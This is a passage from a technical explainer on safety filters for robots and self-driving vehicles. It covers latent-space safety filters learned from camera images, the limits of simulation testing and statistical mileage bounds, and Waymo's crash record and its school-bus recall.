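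Each request for confirmation may have been sensible on its own, but hundreds of cars were uncertain for the same reason and relied on the same limited source of help. The outage also disrupted mobile networks. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. By July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was pressing developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency services, according to *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026).

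The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition of a "minimal risk condition" to include a minimum standard. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* cites cars that stopped in junctions and active lanes as evidence that one is needed. A safety filter's final region must therefore exclude places such as junctions, railway lines and fire station entrances, even when the vehicle's speed is zero.

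Even a good rule about where to stop doesn't determine what to do after stopping. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes cases in which a remote operator must choose between leaving a vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) recounts how the Cruise car created such a dilemma when it finally came to rest with a rear wheel on the pedestrian's leg. Leaving the car there would continue the harm, but moving it could make the harm worse.

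### Conflicting constraints and delay

Safety rules can also leave a robot with no permitted action. FEARL's indoor robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. One rule forbids turning left or driving forward when an obstacle is close on the left, and another forbids turning right or driving forward when an obstacle is close on the right. In a narrow gap, both rules apply, so all three actions are forbidden. The outdoor robot avoids this problem because its rules never restrict turning.

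A single constraint can cause the same problem if the vehicle is already in an unsafe state. On wet grass at 10 m/s and 20 m from the ditch, the correct barrier value is 20 − 25 = −5 m. With a gain of 1 per second, the filter requires braking at 3 m/s², but the tyres can supply only 2 m/s². The optimisation then has no solution, so the engineer must specify a fallback in advance, such as full braking. If several constraints conflict, the engineer must also decide which one to relax.

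A correct decision can come too late. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) compares a filter that checks the current state 200 times a second with a planner that runs 20 times a second. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels 5 cm between the filter's checks and 50 cm between the planner's runs.

Frequent checks help only if the sensor data are fresh. On the real robot, FEARL averages each lidar reading over three to five scans at about 10 Hz to reduce noise. If an object appears 15 cm ahead where earlier scans measured 3 m, a five-scan average doesn't fall below the 0.2 m threshold until the fifth new scan, 0.4 seconds after the first. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 m/s, the robot has by then covered 10 of the 15 cm. The software also replaces missing readings with the maximum range of 3 m, so a surface that returns no laser light looks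 like open space.

At higher speeds, even short delays matter. If the utility vehicle must start braking fully 12.5 m from the ditch to stop in time, and the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, it reaches the edge at 2.8 m/s. To allow for a total delay of half a second, the filter must command full braking 17.5 m from the ditch.

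## Constraints learned from camera images

A robot can use lidar distances to avoid a wall, but not to prevent a trailer from spilling its load or a truck from sinking into mud. A person can recognise these failures in a photograph but would struggle to write them as equations over positions and speeds. A *latent safety filter* learns the constraint from labelled images, then uses a world model to determine which states lead to a violation.

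### From labelled images to a safety value

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build the filter in five steps:

1. Record the robot's images and actions, including some failures, and train a world model on them. Its encoder compresses the images into a latent z, and its transition model predicts the next latent for any action.
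2. Label the images that show a failure.
3. Train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe latents and negative for failures.
4. Learn a safety value V(z), and a policy that maximises it, from sequences predicted by the world model. This step needs no further trials on the robot.
5. While the robot runs, predict the latent that each proposed action would produce. If its value is at or below a threshold, use the safety policy's action instead.

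The value satisfies

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted latent after action a. The latents with negative values form the backward reachable tube, as far as the world model predicts it correctly. For the utility vehicle 20 m from the ditch at 10 m/s on wet grass, ℓ is positive, but V is negative if the world model has learned how the vehicle brakes on grass. A single photograph doesn't show speed, so the model also needs earlier frames.

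To make the training converge, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }.

The discount factor γ is less than 1, so a failure lowers the value less the further away it is. If ℓ is 1 for safe latents and −1 for failures, a latent n steps before an unavoidable failure has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. A vehicle that only just fails to stop from 10 m/s on wet grass reaches the ditch after about 5 seconds, or 75 steps at 15 steps per second. With γ = 0.99, the starting latent has a value of 0.06, so a filter with a threshold of zero would let the vehicle continue. The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 that Nakamura and colleagues use in their arm experiments would catch this case.

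The filter either leaves an action alone or replaces it completely. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that training ℓ as a classifier produces values that jump abruptly, which makes them unsuitable for the small corrections that a barrier-function filter makes.

### A car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem for which a grid calculation gives the right answer. They trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a filter that received the car's true position and heading. The first filter's safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states, and the second filter's policy did so from 246. When the recordings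 contained no right turns, the filter classified states that required a right turn as unsafe.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others. It was allowed to push or tilt the others but not knock them over. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the failure rate from 36% to 20%. In one unsafe sequence, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14.

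The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. A controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs spilled only one sweet. A controller with better training spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make its performance worse.

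The filter still worked with differently coloured Skittles bags and a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags but the transition model could not predict how they would move. An off-road vehicle could have the same problem if its encoder recognises mud but its transition model was trained on data from a lighter vehicle.

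### When the world model wrongly predicts safety

A world model can also predict an escape that is physically impossible. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a failure region. When they had it predict a drive into that region, the car "teleported" to a safe place. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) similarly reports that models trained mostly on routine road driving can produce realistic video in which an impending collision doesn't happen.

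Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and if their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter adds the situation to the failure set. It then uses the value function to steer the robot away from states that lead there. The threshold is set by conformal calibration on recordings of familiar situations, which guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed hazards.

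One test of UNISafe used a simulated arm that pulled the middle block from a stack, with 1,000 starting positions. The failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 38% of actions and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the original filter. In a second test, a real arm playing Jenga replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the original filter.

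However, networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and UNISafe did not prevent a crash. ACoFi, the adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues, also failed, because the two value estimates it compares both came from the same faulty world model.

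Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent with the one the encoder produces from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next prediction, up to a fixed limit. The filter searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

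They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per decision, and the others took about 18.

The method is reactive, has no formal safety guarantee, and requires the prediction error to appear early enough. If the utility vehicle holds 10 m/s while passing from gravel to wet grass, it moves as predicted until it brakes. Unless the grass's appearance increases the prediction error, the filter first detects the loss of grip when the vehicle brakes 12.5 m from the ditch, and by then the vehicle needs 25 m to stop. The simulated zone was easier to detect because it changed the car's speed immediately.

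### When the constraint changes after training

A farm robot might be allowed to cross a field in March but not after sowing in April. With the original filter, engineers would have to train a new classifier and value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of what the robot should avoid.

AnySafe adds a small network that measures how similar two latents are in ways that matter for safety. A state counts as a failure if its similarity to the user's image exceeds a calibrated threshold. During training, images chosen at random from the recordings serve as constraints, so a single value function learns to handle many different constraints.

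Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a simulated car with 50 constraint images. It had an F1 score of 0.971, and its safety policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle had an F1 score of 0.980 and kept the car safe in 90.8% of runs. On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, AnySafe could protect a region that lay between those covered by three fixed filters and that all three missed.

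Agrawal and colleagues assume that the constraint image comes from the world model's training data. Their tests define similarity by position, using the car's coordinates or the location of the sweets in the image. The tests therefore show that users can move a forbidden region, but not that they can specify a new kind of harm. To forbid all flooded ground using one photograph of a flooded gateway, an engineer would need labels showing which images contain the same hazard.

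### When the camera does not show the hazard

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines hazards that a colour camera can't show directly. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. The safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it used colour and infrared cameras, but in only 3 when it used colour alone.

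A classifier can be accurate even when its images contain little information about safety. One that used only colour images was right 87% of the time, largely because most images showed safe states. Kim and colleagues estimated that a colour image removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating, while an infrared image removed 80%.

They addressed this by using infrared only during training, when the world model learned to predict both infrared and colour images from colour input. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with infrared. It apparently learned from the extra training that lifting the pan helps.

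In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether one was about to happen. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. Conformal calibration reduced spills from full bottles to 14% of runs, close to the 12% target. But the calibrated camera-only filter allowed the arm to tip an empty bottle in only 18% of runs, compared with 60% for a filter that also used a touch sensor.

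If shallow and deep puddles look alike in a field robot's camera images, calibration can keep the robot out of most deep ones only by making it avoid most shallow ones too.

### When safe and unsafe states share a latent

An encoder may discard information about a hazard even when the camera shows it. The encoder maps many physical states to the same latent, and the set of states that share a latent is called that latent's *fiber*. A filter that reads only the latent and the proposed action must make the same decision for every state in a fiber. If the action is safe from one of those states and unsafe from another, the filter is wrong about one of them.

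*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that this can happen even if the world model predicts every latent perfectly. In a simple case of the paper's example, the state has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. The control input is zero, x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ grows at a rate equal to its own value. The system is safe as long as x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. It stays safe forever if x₂ starts at 0, but becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds if x₂ starts at 0.01. The latent is always 0 in both cases, so no monitor that reads only latents and actions can detect the difference. Cao and Bansal's prediction error would also be zero.

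If the hidden quantity is bounded, the filter can allow for it with a safety margin. Suppose the utility vehicle's latent contains distance and speed but not the surface. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 12.5 m more to stop on wet grass than on gravel, so the filter must treat all gravel as wet grass and keep 12.5 m in reserve, plus an allowance for world-model errors.

### Measuring the cost in refused actions

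In a follow-up from November 2026, Mootz and colleagues measure how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent. They group recorded actions into *cells* with similar latents and similar actions, and label an action safe if the backup controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards, and unsafe otherwise. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one unsafe action.

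As an example, suppose an engineer records 150 cases in which the utility vehicle holds 10 m/s for another tenth of a second before it can brake. This is safe beyond 13.5 m from the ditch on gravel and beyond 26 m on wet grass. The counts are invented:

| Distance to ditch | Gravel, safe | Gravel, unsafe | Wet grass, safe | Wet grass, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 26 m | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
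| 14 to 26 m | 45 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Under 14 m | 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

If the latent omits the surface, each row is one cell. The lower two rows contain unsafe actions as well as 50 of the 100 safe ones, so the overlap is 50%. If the latent includes the surface, gravel and grass have separate cells, and only the 5 safe actions on gravel under 14 m share a cell with unsafe ones, so the overlap is 5%.

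The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe action. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded unsafe action, including all the safe actions in it. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall in these cells, so the filter refuses at least that share. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches this minimum.

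Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filters in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The first filter used the planner's latent. The second used a latent from a world model trained partly on safety labels. The third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The researchers used conformal calibration to set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

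| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs separated | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30.2% | 0% | 39% | 4% |
| Labels added to world model | 94–96% | 31.8% | 10% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 86% | 72% | 7% |

The 600 scene pairs differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The planner's encoder received images of the block, but its latent didn't retain the block, so the filter that used it couldn't distinguish the safe scene from the unsafe one in any pair. The separate encoder retained the block, and its filter let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter. However, a separate encoder can't recover information missing from the images, such as the temperature of the wax.

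The overlap is useful for comparing latents but doesn't predict how many safe actions a trained filter will refuse. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With 50 groups of latents instead of 100, the separate encoder's overlap rose to at least 52%, and with 200 it fell to 37%. A trained filter can also make different decisions within a cell, which is why the first filter refused only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. Training also affects refusals, since a filter given the true positions of the ball and block still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the separate encoder's filter did.

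The separate encoder also had a different network design from the other two, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the labels. Other evidence supports training an encoder for safety. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* that adapting pretrained vision networks while training the safety filter substantially reduced collisions in simulation. The adapted encoder no longer matched the world model's predictions, which is a practical reason to keep a separate encoder for the filter.

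### From robot arms to field vehicles

Real-world tests of the original latent filter, UNISafe, AnySafe, and Cao and Bansal's filter all used robot arms. The cars in these studies were simulated. Fewer tests have used real mobile robots, and those tests used different designs.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports tests of a camera-based filter on a wheeled robot. The filter, trained in simulation without a world model, reduced collisions in most cases, but the robot sometimes ran out of time because it slowed down in crowded areas. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes tests on a real humanoid. With a camera-only filter and a world model, the robot succeeded in 50% of runs and collided in 40%. Combining lidar with the camera worked best, and once the filter used lidar,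 the world model added no significant benefit. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) covers a full-scale vehicle near the limit of its tyres' grip, but its constraint comes from geometry rather than labelled images.

The method is harder to apply to field vehicles because it needs examples of failure. Spilling 150 bags of sweets is cheap, but rolling a full-size truck 150 times is impractical. Engineers could use scale models or simulated rollovers, but the M&M's test suggests that a filter may fail when the new object moves differently. The filter also has less time to act on a vehicle. At 10 m/s and 15 decisions per second, the utility vehicle travels 0.67 m between decisions. On wet grass at that speed, it must start braking 25 m from the ditch, 2.5 seconds before it would otherwise get there.

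For now, an engineer could use a camera-based filter as an extra layer and pass its actions through a simpler filter that uses measured distances and a conservative braking limit. The camera-based filter might still miss a mud hole or cause an unnecessary detour, but it couldn't override the braking that keeps the vehicle out of a mapped ditch.

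## What simulation can and cannot show about field safety

Developers test in simulation because a simulated vehicle can crash millions of times without hurting anyone. The results apply to the real vehicle only if the simulator resembles the field. Engineers call the difference between simulator and field the *sim-to-real gap*. It has four parts: the physics of the vehicle and the ground, the sensor data, the behaviour of other road users, and how often each situation occurs.

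### Four ways a simulator can be wrong

A simulator that uses the wrong friction coefficient can make a dangerous speed look safe. The soil at Baxter and colleagues' test site had a friction coefficient of about 0.4. With a coefficient of 0.7, a typical value for a paved road, a simulated vehicle could take a bend of 25 m radius at up to 13.1 m/s. On the real soil, the tyres would start to slide at 9.9 m/s.

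Simulators that give the controller the true positions of nearby objects hide perception errors like those that made 45 of Miao and colleagues' 54 runs unsafe. Rendering realistic images helps, but results can still differ from those on a real robot. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) scored a robot arm on picking up objects and putting them in a box. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 between two simulators with different lighting, but only 0.59 between the simulator and the real arm, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Lighting therefore seems to explain little of the difference between simulated and real scores. Contact physics and chance variation between real trials are more likely causes.

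Other road users are hard to simulate because they react to the vehicle. Developers often use log replay, which runs new software on recorded drives. In its simplest form, the recorded cars cannot react, so if the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive through the vehicle. Simulated pedestrians can also be too predictable. Someone 3 m from a car's path reaches it in 2 seconds at a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, but in 0.24 seconds at 12.4 m/s, the extreme case in IEEE's data. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 20 m in the first case and 2.4 m in the second.

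A simulator that reproduces every situation perfectly still gives the wrong crash rate if it mixes them in the wrong proportions. Waymo estimates that, on the kinds of streets its cars use, human drivers have 0.10 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A developer who simulated Phoenix's mix of traffic could underestimate the rate in San Francisco by a factor of about four.

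### Searching for failures

Most runs in random simulation are uneventful driving. Falsification searches for failures and can be guided by the rule's robustness, or signed margin. Suppose the utility vehicle starts braking fully at 10 m/s, 25 m from the ditch. If it can brake at 4 m/s², it stops with 12.5 m to spare. At 3 m/s² the margin is 8.3 m, and at 2.5 m/s² it is 5 m. The search keeps reducing the grip, which lowers the braking rate, until the vehicle can't stop before the ditch, at just below 2 m/s².

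*Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first applied to aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances at each step, such as a gust, a late sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of direction. It receives a reward if the system fails and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. An ordinary search might find that the vehicle enters a ditch if its brakes and lidar fail in the same second. Adaptive stress testing would favour a more likely failure, such as one caused by a damp patch followed by one late lidar scan, which is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first.

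Engineers can use *importance sampling* to estimate how often failures occur. They simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then weight each result by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation. Suppose the braking available to the utility vehicle follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s². The vehicle fails if it gets less than 2 m/s², which happens about once in 31,600 approaches. In 100,000 ordinary simulations, an engineer would expect about three failures.

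If the engineer centres the simulated braking rates on 2 m/s² instead, half the runs fail. A failure at just under 2 m/s² then counts as 0.000335 of a failure, and one at 1.8 m/s² counts as 0.000014. With 1,000 of these runs, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 7%. The same precision would take about 7 million ordinary runs.

This estimate depends on the assumed bell curve. If the standard deviation is actually 0.3 m/s², the failure rate is about 14 times higher. Researchers have used importance sampling to evaluate self-driving software, but Badithela and colleagues caution that the real mix of environments is hard to model, which can bias the guarantees.

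A search that finds no failure in simulation may have missed one, because it varies only the quantities that engineers chose and may stop before reaching a rare combination of them. If every simulated slope is dry, the search can't show what happens on a wet one. Finding no failure also doesn't put a bound on the failure rate in the field, because the search doesn't sample situations in proportion to how often they occur there.

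### How many miles without a failure?

Random testing does give a bound. If failures occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This chance is about 5% when rn = 3, so after n miles without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

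To show that its cars cause fewer deaths than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a developer would have to drive them 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000), or about 275 million, miles without a death. The research institute RAND published this result in 2016. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

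A simulator can cover 275 million miles quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated deaths. Approval rules therefore require developers to show that their simulators are credible.

Off-road trials are short compared with the distance needed to show a low collision rate. TravSUITE's collision-free run on a 1.4 km course is compatible with a rate of up to 2.1 collisions per kilometre. Showing a rate below one per 1,000 km would require 3,000 km of driving without a collision, or more than 2,100 laps of the course.

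The US military research agency DARPA set up its RACER programme to make off-road vehicles drive themselves at speeds closer to those of human drivers. In the first experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, in spring 2022, three teams completed more than 40 autonomous runs of about 2 miles each and reached speeds just under 20 mph. Even if those 80 or so miles had required no interventions, they would show only that interventions occur less than once every 27 miles on average. Later experiments used longer routes, higher speeds and a heavier vehicle, but even 1,000 miles without an intervention would only lower the bound to one every 333 miles.

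Distance can also be the wrong measure of testing. A thousand miles of open desert provide almost no evidence about how a vehicle handles ditches. To show that it drives into a ditch less than once in 1,000 approaches, the engineer needs about 3,000 approaches without a failure, however many miles they take.

### Correcting simulations with real trials

Developers can reduce the number of real trials they need by combining them with simulations. In a *paired run*, the engineer recreates a real trial's conditions in the simulator and compares the two results. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the pairs to correct a larger set of simulations:

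estimate = average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose the utility vehicle makes 50 real approaches to a line painted on wet ground and stops in time in 43 of them. Run on the same 50 approaches, the simulator predicts success in those 43 cases and in four of the seven failures. It therefore overestimates the success rate by 4/50, or 8 percentage points. In another 5,000 simulations, the vehicle stops in time 96% of the time, so the corrected estimate is 88%.

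The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 86%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.6 points. Combining them with the simulation results reduces the margin to about 7.5 points. Reaching that margin without the simulator would take about 81 real trials.

*Control variates* work in a similar way but adjust how much weight the simulations receive. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

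(1/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) × Var(F),

where n is the number of pairs, k the number of extra simulations, ρ the correlation between real and simulated results, and Var(F) the variance of the real results. In the braking example, ρ is about 0.63, so the simulations reduce the variance by 39%. With a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited simulations, the reduction would be 81%. With no correlation, the simulations add nothing.

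In one driving case, Luo and colleagues found that 138 paired samples gave as precise an estimate as 807 samples without the cheaper measurements. According to the formula, a reduction this large requires a correlation of at least 0.9. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to places with little test data. In an experiment that treats Germany as a new market, it uses features from camera images to help estimate a motion planner's error there.

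Robot arms have shown smaller gains. Badithela and colleagues took a controller trained to pick up a tomato and tested it on other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 objects in paired trials and up to 700 more in simulation alone. The paired results had a correlation of 0.72, and the average width of the confidence interval for the arm's score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method saved over 25% of the real trials needed to reach that width without simulation. A second controller had a correlation of 0.59 when they tested it from four starting positions, and the method saved over 20% of real trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared.

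Badithela and colleagues use confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, provided the trials are random draws from the conditions of interest. They found that intervals based on control variates can miss the true average more often than their stated confidence level allows when the real sample is small, and that adding simulations can make this worse.

These methods estimate averages, so they help little with rare disasters. If a vehicle fails once in a million approaches and the simulator never predicts the failure, all 50 pairs will almost certainly agree, and the correction will be zero. Luo and colleagues stress that developers must also measure extreme outcomes and test known failure modes.

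### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's fleet is one of the few with enough miles for a useful comparison with human drivers. Its 271.3 million driverless miles, in five metropolitan areas, give these rates:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
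| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo bases the human benchmark on police reports and estimates of the miles that passenger vehicles drive on similar roads, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An earlier, similarly designed study covered 56.7 million miles and passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo says the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

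Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A true average as high as 8.8 could plausibly produce Waymo's count, but 8.8 is still 85% below the benchmark.

One objection is that the benchmark for all injuries includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but the share varies by location. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the correction can't account for most of Waymo's advantage.

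The results are harder to apply elsewhere. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark also averages over all human drivers, including drunk ones, so a careful driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with the 169 predicted.

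The comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, even though the mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles. RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths, while Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate includes freeways and rural roads. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, as well as dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash.

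### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and stay stopped. An engineer could write this in signal temporal logic as a rule that whenever a stopped bus displays these signals, the car stays still until they end. Waymo's cars nevertheless passed stopped school buses repeatedly.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a conflict between the software's goals of waiting for school buses and not blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some encounters, the software then wrongly identified the waiting car as blocking a bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The feature for avoiding priority vehicles had existed before, but according to Waymo, this behaviour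 appeared only with the new release.

The company dates the first known case to 22 September. On the same day in Atlanta, a car without a safety operator stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front while students were getting off. It passed the bus's extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

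Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company validated a fix, installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall report lists 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, since the installation took until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in the hours around the start and end of the school day until the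 company could guarantee compliance.

A later incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

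If remote assistants wrongly clear 1% of the buses they are asked about, cars that follow their answers will pass those buses even if the software is otherwise perfect. Correcting the priority between two goals can't prevent this kind of error, and a simulation in which the assistants always answer correctly would not reveal it. A search only for collisions would probably miss both this error and a wrong priority, because the cars could break the rule without hitting anyone.

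On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and the inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says its cars have received no citations for school bus violations since March.

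These incidents show that violations continued after the recall, but they do not show whether the recall made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so the later period may include many more encounters with buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate a rate. The number of violations is also uncertain. For Atlanta, Claims Journal gives six and Education Week (2026) gives nine.

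Waymo said its November updates made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. This may be true, since human drivers often break the rule for school buses too. But cars that break the rule less often than human drivers would still not satisfy a constraint that they must always obey.

### Testing safely and updating software

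Field tests of a new safety constraint need protection that doesn't depend on that constraint. Engineers can put speed limits, minimum distances and an emergency stop in a separate program or circuit, like AlphaTruck's hardware power cut-off.

A human safety operator may react too late. Suppose the utility vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s on gravel and must start braking 12.5 m from the ditch to stop in time. If the operator waits until that point to see whether the vehicle brakes, then takes one second to react, braking starts 2.5 m from the ditch and the vehicle enters it at 8.9 m/s. The engineer should therefore run the first tests on a flat field, with a painted line in place of the ditch.

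When an operator takes over during a trial, nobody sees what the software would have done next. A cautious operator can also make the same software look worse by taking over more often than a relaxed one would, so teams need to set the criteria for taking over before the trial and apply them to every version they compare.

Software updates weaken evidence from earlier tests. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the August 2025 release introduced the school bus problem. That release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles at the rate NHTSA gives. Even with no deaths, that distance could only show that the death rate was below about 17 times the US average.

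Restarting the mileage count after every software update would make it almost impossible to collect enough miles. Developers can instead replay recorded drives with the new software, test the changed parts more heavily and release the update to a few vehicles first. Luo and colleagues' method can also use results from an earlier version in place of simulations. The old results help to the extent that the two versions perform well and badly in the same situations. However, even when the correlation is strong overall, the new version can newly fail in one rare situation, such as waiting for a school bus.

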